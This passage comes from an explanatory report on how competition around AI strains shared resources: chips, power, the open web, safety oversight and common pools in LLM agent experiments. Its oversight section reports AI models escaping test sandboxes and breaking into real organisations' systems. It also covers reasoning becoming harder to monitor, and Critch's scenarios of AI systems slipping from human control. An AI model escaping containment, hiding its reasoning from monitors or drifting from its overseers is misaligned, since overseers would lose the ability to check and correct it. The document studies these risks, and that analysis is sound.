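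The example exaggerates the waste because its prize is fixed. More computing power can also produce better models and serve more customers, and that part of the spending isn't self-defeating. Nobody knows how much of the demand for chips comes from the wish to stay ahead, but governments clearly care about staying ahead. In 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The restrictions cost American companies sales, but they make sense if the aim is to keep a rival behind.

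### Prices, obligations or caps?

Governments can mostly rely on prices to allocate chips and memory, while helping people who can't afford a phone and preventing manufacturers from rigging prices. Limiting how much memory AI companies may buy would make phones cheaper, but largely at the expense of memory makers, and it would weaken the incentive to build new factories.

Prices work less well for the grid's reserve, because a household can't buy a private share of it. An obligation on large new customers fits better. They could be required to bring their own power plant, pay for enough new capacity or agree to lose power first in a shortage. Most of PJM's disputes are about how to divide that obligation, so they involve bargaining as well as free-riding.

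If developers buy computing power mainly to stay ahead, they need a limit that binds all of them. In the example, capping each developer's spending at 5 would raise its expected gain from 25 to 45. A tax that doubled the price of chips would halve the number each developer bought. Each would still spend 25 and win half the time, but half the money would go to the government instead of into making more chips. Either measure would fail if a serious rival were exempt. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, limits on computing power can also make AGI less safe when there are few firms.

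None of these problems is an existential danger in itself. Higher memory prices mean fewer phones, and an arms race in chips wastes money. A long power cut in freezing weather can kill people, and a grid that ran short of power on 13 days a year would do serious economic damage, but the harm would be regional and engineers could restore the supply. The larger danger is what developers do with the computing power they get. Scarcity may reduce that danger for a time, because a developer that can't get enough chips or electricity has to move more slowly. Building power plants faster would make the grid safer, but it could also speed up the AI race.

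## Is AI training using up the open web?

Developers need text as well as chips and electricity, and they get much of it by copying public web pages. Copying a page doesn't remove it, so any number of companies could train on the same encyclopedia without leaving less text for anyone else. But AI companies can weaken four things that open publishing depends on.

| What could run down | How |
|---|---|
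| Server capacity | AI companies download pages at the site owner's expense |
| Visits and income | Readers get an answer from AI and don't visit the site |
| Willingness to publish openly | Authors lock up their work or stop writing |
| The share of text written by people | AI writing fills the pages that later models learn from |

### Who pays for the copying?

A crawler is a program that downloads a page, follows its links and does the same with the pages it finds. People mostly read the same popular pages, so Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, keeps copies of those pages on servers near them. Crawlers also fetch obscure pages, which Wikimedia's main data centre has to supply at greater cost. According to Wikimedia, bots account for 35 percent of its page views but 65 percent of its most expensive traffic. On average, a bot's page view therefore causes more than three times as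 much of this expensive traffic as a person's.

Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that demand for Wikimedia's content has surged since the start of 2024, especially for its 144 million images, videos and other files. The bandwidth used to download these files had risen by 50 percent by spring 2025, an increase that Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* attributes to AI crawlers. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes similar strain on volunteer software projects, which can't easily afford to sue.

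AI companies cause only part of this traffic. Deck (2026) reports in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that bots made about 34 percent of page views across more than 5,000 websites in late 2026, and that about 29 percent of that bot traffic was related to AI. AI bots therefore made about a tenth of all page views. Using another company's data, Benjamin (2026) reports a slightly higher figure in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, and a rise of more than 60 percent in a year.

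Of the four problems, this one is closest to Hardin's overgrazed pasture, because several companies repeatedly download the same pages, which harms the site's owner and other visitors. But a server has an owner, who can block a crawler or charge its operator. Wikimedia now charges heavy users such as Google and Meta and slows down certain scrapers, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). Anyone may copy Wikipedia's text for free, so Wikimedia instead sells fast, reliable delivery, which is limited.

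### A request that nobody enforces

A website owner can object to crawling in robots.txt, a text file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. To refuse GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI, the owner needs only two lines, one naming the crawler and one disallowing the whole site. Martijn Koster proposed the file in 1994 after robots had swamped servers with requests. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining robots.txt* that the original text described the arrangement as "not enforced by anybody". The protocol became a formal internet standard in 2022, but a crawler that ignores the file can still download the pages.

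Search engines had good reason to comply with the file. Most site owners welcomed search engines because they sent visitors to the sites they copied, but an engine that ignored the file would have encouraged owners to block it. A company that copies a page for training sends the site no visitors in return.

That puts developers in the same position as the ten users who wore out their shared resource. If most developers ignore opt-outs, site owners will put their pages behind logins and everyone will lose access. But if only one developer obeys the opt-outs, it leaves the text to its rivals. The risk of a lawsuit or a bad reputation can give developers a reason to obey anyway.

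Many crawlers obey robots.txt anyway. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, from a company that sells tools for tracking bots, reports that bots follow the file 98.5 percent of the time. That average covers all bots, including ordinary search engines, and probably misses crawlers that pose as human readers. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) describes a stricter test, in which researchers gave a website three versions of the file. One set a 30-second delay between pages, another limited bots to certain pages, and the third disallowed most bots entirely. Compliance by AI search crawlers ranged from 35 to 90 percent, depending on the version.

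*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to some 50 publishers' sites in a month, and that only 0.15 percent were for robots.txt. This low share doesn't necessarily mean the crawlers ignored the file, because the standard lets a crawler download it once a day and then fetch as many pages as it likes. The share also amounts to 1.5 million requests, or about 1,000 a day for each site.

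Robots.txt is less effective when a chatbot fetches a page because a user has asked about it. Fox (2026) found in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* that most bots that do this ignore the file. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* that ChatGPT's bot was reaching sites that had disallowed it, and that OpenAI's documentation allows for this. Such a bot acts more like a browser than a crawler, but the site owner still pays to deliver the page and may get no reader.

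### How much of the web has opted out?

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) measured the first wave of opt-outs. They studied C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public collections of web text that developers use for training. Their sample of about 14,000 websites combined the nearly 4,000 that supplied the most text with 10,000 chosen at random. They used archived copies to track each site's rules from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's text as restricted if its robots.txt completely blocked at least one of the main AI or archiving crawlers.

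| Share of text restricted | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All text in the three collections | about 1% | 5–7% |
| Text from the largest sites | under 3% | 20–33% |
| News text from the largest sites | 3% | nearly 45% |

The rise began soon after OpenAI and Google published names that site owners could list to refuse training, in August and September 2023. Owners refused some companies far more often than others. Among the largest sites in C4, those that blocked OpenAI held 25.9 percent of the text, compared with 13.3 percent for those that blocked Anthropic and 4.1 percent for those that blocked Meta. An opt-out that lists companies by name therefore favours developers that site owners don't know about.

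The latest measurements count sites instead of text, so they can't show whether the trend in the table has continued. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers 10,000 of the most popular websites in November 2026. Among the 6,368 with a readable robots.txt, 14.3 to 17.8 percent refused any given training crawler. At most 9.8 percent refused any given bot that builds search results or fetches pages for users.

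Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, from a company that sells scraping tools, gives a much higher figure for top sites in September. Estimates depend heavily on what counts as blocking. AnswerIndex at first reported that 25.2 percent of sites blocked GPTBot, because it included sites that refused access to their robots.txt file. Without those sites, the figure fell to 16.8 percent. Either way, most popular sites have not opted out, but news publishers, whose text is fresh and edited, seem much more likely to have done so.

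### Fewer visitors and fewer answers

Publishers can also lose visits when readers get what they need from an AI answer. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a way for websites to set terms and prices for AI agents, cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults who made 68,879 Google searches in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits, compared with 15 percent when there was no summary. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1 percent of visits. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, and summaries may appear mostly on questions that need less reading.

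*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) comes closer to isolating the cause. It compares search traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in German or French, before and after Google introduced its AI summaries. Traffic to the English articles fell relative to the others. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports that a University of Washington paper put Wikipedia's loss at about 5 percent, and that Google disputes the measure. A loss that size would hurt a newspaper but wouldn't close it. The loss also comes from AI search, so a publisher can't prevent it by opting out of training.

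The evidence is stronger for sites where volunteers answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 percent relative to these other sites. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found a decline on Stack Overflow, but none in programming communities on Reddit, perhaps because people use Reddit partly to socialize.

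Here the free-riders are ordinary users. Someone who asks a chatbot gets a quick private answer but leaves no public record of it for the next person with the same question or for training the next model. This matters little if the chatbot could already answer the question, but it matters more for new software, where someone has to work out the answer first and may no longer post it.

### When models learn from models

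AI can also change the text that remains. Suppose the web has ten pages, each on a different subject. A model learns how common each subject is and writes ten new pages, choosing each page's subject at random in those proportions. Each subject has a 35 percent chance of being left out (0.9 to the tenth power), so on average only 6.5 subjects survive. If the next model learns only from the new pages, it can't write about the lost subjects, and its own pages cover only 4.9 subjects on average. Lost subjects never come back, so if this continues, all ten pages will eventually be about the same subject, which is a simple form of model collapse.

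Keeping the old pages prevents this. If each model is trained on the original ten pages plus everything written since, at least one page on every subject remains. The table shows the average chance that two pages picked at random are about different subjects. The same page can be picked twice.

| Rounds of AI writing | Each model learns only from the latest ten pages | Each model learns from all pages so far |
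|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 81% | 88% |
| 5 | 53% | 86% |
| 20 | 11% | 85% |

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed the first process in real models. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write the training text for the next model, and repeated this. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when a tenth of the original text stayed in the training data.

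Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that replacing all the old data is unrealistic. In a simple statistical model, they proved that errors keep growing if each round's data replace the previous round's, but stay below a fixed limit if the data accumulate. They found the same difference in experiments with small models of text, images and molecules. Developers' situation is closer to accumulation, since they can keep copies of the web from before 2022. But old copies contain nothing about later events, so developers still need people to write about those.

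*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 percent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages sampled from the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes copies of the web, and is corrected for the mistakes of AI detectors. The share has been rising by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

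The AI text is mostly in places that matter less for training. It appeared on 27.5 percent of pages from the most obscure websites, compared with 11.6 percent of pages from the best-connected ones and about 6 percent of American government and university pages. English-language pages had nearly twice the rate of pages without English. These figures cover every page online, old and new. Visokay and colleagues cite an analysis by the company Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles rose sharply and then levelled off between early 2025 and early 2026. Another study they cite found signs of AI use in about 9 percent of American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025.

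There is little sign that AI text on the web has harmed current models. Visokay and colleagues expect that models could come to write less like people and more like their predecessors, but they didn't test for this. Models have improved greatly while the share of AI text on the web has risen, which is evidence against a general collapse so far. The AI text could still be harmful, because developers filter out poor pages and get data from other sources, which may hide its effects.

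### From opting out to charging

Some publishers have moved from refusing individual crawlers to refusing all bots they haven't approved. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, did so in May 2026. The newspaper's list of approved bots has more than 60 entries, including three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company. About 2 percent of 1,000 leading English-language publishers now refuse bots by default, Deck reports. People Inc., a magazine publisher, also blocks more than 30,000 bots at the server, where they can't ignore the rule.

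Smaller sites have less bargaining power, so some intermediaries bargain for them. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers pages for millions of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that charges crawlers for each page. That September, Reddit, Yahoo and others backed Really Simple Licensing, a standard for adding licence terms and prices to robots.txt. But blocking can reduce a site's traffic. Fox points out that Cloudflare's strictest setting against training also blocks the crawlers that Google, Apple and Microsoft use for search. An owner who wants to stay in search results has to use a weaker setting and can only ask companies not to train on the site.

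A publisher's power to charge also depends on the courts, and early American rulings partly favoured each side. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but not build a library of pirated ones. Two days later, another judge decided a similar case in favour of Meta because the authors had shown too little harm to their sales, but he suggested that other authors could win with better evidence. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Both cases concerned books, and neither settled what robots.txt means in law.

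At the end of October 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed a single opt-out that covers training by all of them. In *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, Kelley proposes a short robots.txt entry to replace a long list of crawlers. Kelley works at Anthropic and submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. Anthropic is already adopting the entry, Google plans to in 2027, and OpenAI, in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, promises to do so "in the coming months".

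The draft has no official standing. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) explains that an IETF group has worked on such preferences for nearly two years and has other drafts that are further along. She thinks the four companies are large enough to make their draft the standard in practice, but notes that it omits search and AI answers, which now worry publishers more. Other critics quoted by Abu-Fadel object that the draft treats silence as permission and that the companies haven't promised to stop buying text from outside scrapers.

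The joint announcement eases the cooperation problem a little, since each company gives up text knowing that three large rivals have promised to do the same. But Meta hasn't joined, and outsiders can't easily check what a company trained on, whereas users of the lasting commons that Ostrom studied could usually catch rule-breakers. The European Union's code of practice for AI models adds some outside pressure, because companies that sign it commit to respecting machine-readable opt-outs.

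### A depleted commons or an enclosed one?

AI companies have not used up the text already online, but site owners are restricting access to it in a way that resembles enclosure, the process by which English landowners fenced off common land. Companies that can afford licences keep their access, and those that copied pages before the owners objected keep their copies. Researchers, archives and new companies are more likely to be shut out. Common Crawl gives its copies away, yet popular sites refuse its crawler more often than any other training crawler, according to AnswerIndex. About 82 percent of the sites with a readable robots.txt still let it in.

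Depletion better describes the decline in new public answers on sites like Stack Overflow and the strain on servers whose owners can't keep crawlers out. Charging for access could relieve the servers, but it would do less to keep new answers coming, because a payment to the website doesn't necessarily reach the volunteers who write them.

The open web is an example of a commons problem, but one that would not itself lead to catastrophic conflict. If the problem became severe, the public would have fewer free sources and AI models would have less information about recent events. Publishers and AI companies are already fighting over access, but through lawsuits, server settings and contracts.

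## Can competition wear down oversight that everyone relies on?

Oversight requires people to test AI systems for dangers, tell others about accidents and fix known weaknesses. This work protects many people who don't contribute to it, so free-riding can weaken oversight too, though its parts weaken in different ways.

| Part of oversight | Kind of good | How it can run down |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety tests and accident reports | Public good | One developer bears the cost and its rivals share the benefit, so too few appear |
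| Attention of reviewers, software maintainers and regulators | Common-pool resource | Everyone who sends them work uses time that others need |
| Public trust in AI companies | Close to a common-pool resource | One company's accident costs the others trust as well |
| AI models that reason in readable text | Mostly a public good | A developer gives up some performance to make everyone safer |

### Learning from a rival's accident

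On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar escapes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that, across six of them, its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. The test instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

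OpenAI's disclosure was a public good, but OpenAI bore most of the burden. Within days, outsiders demanded a much fuller account, as Forlini (2026) describes in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face hack happened*. One of them was John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at a rival company.

Suppose reporting an accident costs a developer 10 in lawsuits and bad press, and saves each of its four rivals 5. The rivals would gain 20 between them, but the developer would lose 10, so it doesn't report. If all five developers had one accident each and reported it, each would end up 10 better off than if none had reported.

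*FLARE-AI* (2026) finds little evidence that developers publish reports of flaws in their models or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. Free-riding is only part of the reason they seem to keep quiet. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists antitrust law, liability and contracts among the barriers to sharing, so a company's lawyers may block a report that its engineers would be willing to share.

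Some sharing happens in private. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, arranged an agreement for its members to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and ways around a model's safeguards. The Forum's *Progress Update* says that this has helped members make their models safer, though outsiders can't check the claim. The arrangement turns a public good into a club good, like the theatre performance in the first table. Members have a reason to contribute because the Forum could exclude a company that takes information without sharing any, but developers outside the club don't get the information. The Forum plans to include some of them, and describes incident reporting as an emerging channel.

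*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends copying aviation, where industry-wide schemes collect safety reports and protect the senders' privacy. In the example, confidentiality would remove much of the cost of 10. It would have helped OpenAI less, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have gone public if its victim had stayed silent.

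Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence that companies sometimes report what they could have hidden. But Anthropic also had a selfish reason to be open, because it could look good by comparison with OpenAI. Its post lists several ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's, mostly to its own advantage.

Companies can also fail to learn from their own accidents. OpenAI's August technical report showed that the company had missed several warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Better incentives to share lessons would not have helped with those OpenAI had overlooked.

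### More flaws than people can fix

Much of the world's software relies on open-source code, which anyone may use but small, often unpaid teams maintain. In 2026 Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects for security flaws, an effort it calls Project Glasswing. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 projects, and they had fixed 97 (6 percent). These are Anthropic's own figures, quoted by the open-source security site Openwall (2026). Five months into the effort, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger.

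The time fixes normally take can't fully explain why maintainers have fixed so few flaws. Even if all 202 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 13 percent of those flaws months later. Some maintainers may have fixed other flaws without telling Anthropic.

By VulnCheck's count, only 9.8 percent of the models' findings had reached a maintainer at that point, because people had to check each one first. Companies' security teams and open-source developers also tell VulnCheck that the number of reports is overwhelming them.

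A maintainer's time is a common-pool resource because it is limited and almost anyone can send a report. Suppose a maintainer can handle ten reports a week, and five companies each find ten suspected flaws, two of them serious. If every company checks its findings and sends only the serious ones, the maintainer fixes all ten. If one company skips the checking and sends everything, 18 reports arrive, and the maintainer handles ten of them in no particular order. On average, 0.9 of the careless company's serious flaws go unfixed, along with 3.6 of the other companies'. The careless company avoids the work of checking, while the others suffer most of the damage.

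If all five companies send everything without checking it, the maintainer reaches only two of the ten serious flaws. A company that then starts checking its own reports gains little, because the other four still send 40 reports.

Anthropic shows some restraint. According to Anthropic (2026), outside security firms help check its findings, and it considers how busy maintainers are before contacting them. Even so, it lowered its published totals in November after discovering that many of its reports duplicated one another. Each duplicate probably took some of a maintainer's time.

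The comparison with overfishing has limits. A real flaw exists whether or not anyone reports it, and attackers with similar models may find it too, so the best number of reports may be very high. Money can also buy more attention. Anthropic says that Oracle now finds and fixes flaws several times faster than before, and that a recent release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual. Volunteers can't hire staff, so the overload is worst for software whose users were already free-riding on unpaid work.

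Rivalry between AI developers explains little of this, because a company with such a model and no competitors could have sent just as many reports. Competition matters more for the supervision of AI agents, since companies that hurry to deploy agents also give people more to check. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that agents could overload their human supervisors before anyone can step in.

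### One company's accident, another's lobbying

The breach at Hugging Face caused trouble for companies that had nothing to do with it. Many of them make or use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models that broke out were OpenAI's, and the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the breach mainly to a research model that only OpenAI staff could use. But many people in the industry think open-weight models are only three to six months behind the best closed ones. Users can sometimes remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and developers can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

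*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and others reacted on 24 July by signing an open letter urging the American government not to ban open-weight models. Three days later, dozens of companies announced an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence. Anthropic joined neither effort, but Amodei said in a statement that he had never called for a ban. He wanted the government to test every model above a certain level of capability, whether open or closed.

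Trust is a shared resource to the extent that politicians and the public can't tell careful developers from careless ones. A company that neglects to seal off its test environment saves itself time, but the whole industry may then face stricter rules.

It is hard to say how much of the political pressure came from the accident. Axios had reported on 20 July, a day before OpenAI's disclosure, that the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models. Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reports that the White House was already working on a voluntary framework for advanced AI under a June order. The open letter shows that companies feared a ban, but it doesn't measure how much trust they had lost.

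Unlike the collapse of a fishery, a loss of trust can benefit the public. Anthropic's review showed that OpenAI was not the only developer whose models had broken into real systems during tests, so people who became more suspicious of other companies had some reason to. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for AI developers, told Fortune (2026) that the breach should be a wake-up call. If the breach leads to better safeguards, careful companies may be worse off, but everyone else will benefit.

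When companies share a reputation, an accident at one hurts the others too. This gives them a reason to help that company avoid another accident, but they may also prefer that nobody hears about the first.

### Giving up readable reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act. This text, called a chain of thought, can reveal that a model intends to do something harmful. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations warned that developers could lose this advantage through choices they make for other reasons. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give three main examples:

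- Heavy training that rewards only correct answers may let the text drift away from readable English.
- Training a model to make its reasoning shorter or more presentable may make the text a less faithful record.
- New designs may let models reason in internal numbers, without writing anything down.

The researchers asked developers to consider such losses when deciding what to train and release. Unlike those researchers, Delaney, Guest and Araujo base their warning in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* on rivalry between companies. A model that doesn't have to reason in words might perform just as well at lower cost. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept readable reasoning, but each may drop it for fear of being outcompeted. Delaney and colleagues call a developer's cost of keeping it the "monitorability tax" and compare it with what society gains.

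The size of the tax determines which game the developers are playing. If it is small, developers that value readable reasoning are in a stag hunt, and reassurance that their rivals will also preserve it is enough. If it is large, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and only a binding rule would help.

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) hope the situation resembles a stag hunt. They think most leading developers value readable reasoning but hesitate to make sacrifices for it without knowing that competitors will too. They propose that every developer publish five standard indicators. None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind currently publishes all five, although at least one of them has published each indicator.

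Evidence from 2026 suggests that publication may not be enough. In September, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that Astra could do far more without writing out any reasoning. This drew a lot of criticism, but OpenAI released the model anyway. Google DeepMind said that its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning was still legible, and Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

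A race would push all three developers in this direction, but so might ordinary technical progress. A company with no rivals would also want cheaper, more capable models. Outsiders don't know how much performance the developers would have had to sacrifice to prevent the decline, so they can't tell how much of it is due to competition.

The industry's own norm leaves room for competition to weaken it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers not to train a model's reasoning to look nice, "all else equal", a condition that seldom holds when a rival is close. Korbak and colleagues point out that making the reasoning public could even backfire, because a company would be tempted to train it to look harmless to avoid embarrassment.

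One of the report's co-authors writes in *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* that policies to preserve readable reasoning seem less clearly beneficial than they did when the project began. The post calls for research to lower the tax on keeping reasoning readable. A lower tax would help in either game, and a low enough one would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

### Handing over decisions because rivals do

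Oversight is of little use if people can no longer act on what they learn. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how competition might cause this.

In his first story, companies buy software that advises their managers and later replaces them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, and they switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing, and since goods are cheap and plentiful, it is hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people are certain that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking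 water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too, and countries with loose rules attract the new companies until stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it tends to continue whoever carries out each step. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI wouldn't stop the process, because others would take its place, so he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

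*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any AI system tries to seize power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does the work, that need shrinks. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to keep its citizens content. When people lose influence in one area, they can then lose it in others, as when companies use their wealth to influence laws and culture. A company or country that keeps people in charge for their own sake risks falling behind those that don't.

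This kind of delegation is partly a commons problem. A company that lets AI make its decisions keeps the profit from acting faster, while everyone shares the loss of human control. But the company also bears some of the risk, since bad decisions by its AI can ruin it.

### Would aligned AI protect its owners?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, replied that Critch's story doesn't explain why the owners lose out. A company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders could automate just as fast and trade just as much, and still pay them the proceeds. If air or water ran short, the AI would work as hard to secure them for its owners as it did to supply the factories. It would also warn the board about what was likely to happen. If AI systems did none of this, Christiano would call them misaligned, and he thought better alignment was the easiest way to prevent such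 an outcome.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. A board might begin by meeting its AI chief executive regularly, find that the meetings slowed the company down, and tell the AI to carry on without meeting. Every board would want the others to stop doing this, but none would want to stop alone. Christiano considers an AI that keeps its board satisfied while drifting from what the board really wants a textbook case of misalignment.

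Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people. Suppose most owners reinvest 99 percent of their income, and one reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that this owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share reinvested, the loss is only about a third. By either estimate, the owner would be thousands of times richer than at the start. Critch accepted that the cost is tiny in the long run but thought that ignoring human values could bring a decisive advantage early on, in steps too small to alarm anyone.

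The researcher Carl Shulman added that governments would step in. A few powers control most of the AI industry, and they have regulated companies for much weaker reasons than human extinction. If aligned AI advisers warned their leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else, Shulman expected those leaders to cooperate as they have on avoiding nuclear war, rather than as they have on climate change. Critch was less confident. He saw a 10 percent or greater chance that a race between cultures to give up control would end in extinction this century, compared with at most about 3 percent for a takeover from a single source.

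Critch also agreed that his scenario involves a bargaining failure, because all the boards would rather make a deal to slow down. In his account, companies face a commons problem and can't agree on a way out, partly because antitrust law discourages them from trying.

Christiano's reply works better for shareholders than for people who own very little. An AI that serves a company's owners perfectly would look after workers the company no longer needs only if the owners cared about them. This situation worries Kulveit and colleagues. Aligned advisers could warn ordinary citizens too, but citizens could act on the warning only while they still had votes, property or some other power.

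The reply also assumes that developers learn to align AI before people hand over control. Shulman thought that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the danger, but he agreed with Critch about what could go wrong without it. He saw competition as the main reason people would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

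## Do AI agents overuse the resources they share?

If people hand more decisions to AI systems, those systems will draw on shared resources, such as a pool of computing power or a neighbourhood's stored electricity. Researchers study how they might behave in experiments with LLM agents, which are large language models set up to plan and act repeatedly. Agents in these experiments often take too much, for at least three reasons.

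| Cause | How to recognise it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | An agent gains by taking more, even after counting its own later losses | A cap or a charge |
| Impatience | An agent takes more now and later loses more than it gained | Better planning |
| Miscoordination | Nobody gains when too many take at once, but the agents can't work out who should hold back | Talk, a queue or assigned turns |

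### A fishery run by language models

The best-known test is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents running the same language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. A full run lasts 12 months. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river, use the same arithmetic.

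If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake recovers each month, and each agent ends the year with 120 tons. If they empty it in the first month, each gets 20 tons. But an agent can gain by free-riding. Suppose one takes 20 tons while the other four take 10 each. That leaves 40 tons, which double to 80, and the group must cut its next catch from 50 tons to 30 to restore the lake. If all five share the cut equally, each loses 4 tons. The free-rider ends up 6 tons ahead, and the other four lose 16 tons between them.

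Most of the 2024 models did much worse than a shrewd free-rider would have. Of the 13 models in the main comparison, eight never kept a resource going for the full year and usually exhausted it within a month or two. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept the resource going all year in 53 percent of its runs.

Poor reasoning probably explains much of this. When the researchers asked models for a single catch without any discussion, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time. In another test, they told each agent how much the group could take before the stock shrank, to make it ask "What if everybody does that?" Runs lasted four months longer on average. But the agents also no longer had to do the arithmetic themselves, so moral reasoning may have had little to do with the improvement.

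Letting the agents talk also helped, and among the four models that survived most often, overuse was 22 percent higher when they couldn't. The clearest free-riding came from a newcomer that the researchers had told to maximise its own profit. When it joined four cooperating copies of GPT-4o, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 percent.

### Newer models, same lake

Newer models still have trouble with this game. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needed 7 fish a round to survive, so five agents needed 35 of the 50 the lake could supply. The agents could talk to each other, but only 52.5 percent of runs lasted all 12 rounds without an agent starving.

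The figure rose to 75 percent when agents could also write binding laws as short computer programs and vote on them. That difference is no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrects for multiple comparisons.

In a harder version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 32.5 fish a round. The agents could all survive if they saved enough in the early rounds, but they had no margin for error. Only 5 percent of runs succeeded, with or without laws. The failures may reflect impatience, since the shortage was predictable, but small mistakes could also have caused them.

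In the harshest version, the lake ended up supplying 28 fish a round, too few for five agents. The agents often proposed expelling members but then voted the proposals down. Self-interest was only part of the reason, since even agents who would have stayed voted for expulsion only 18 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for those facing expulsion.

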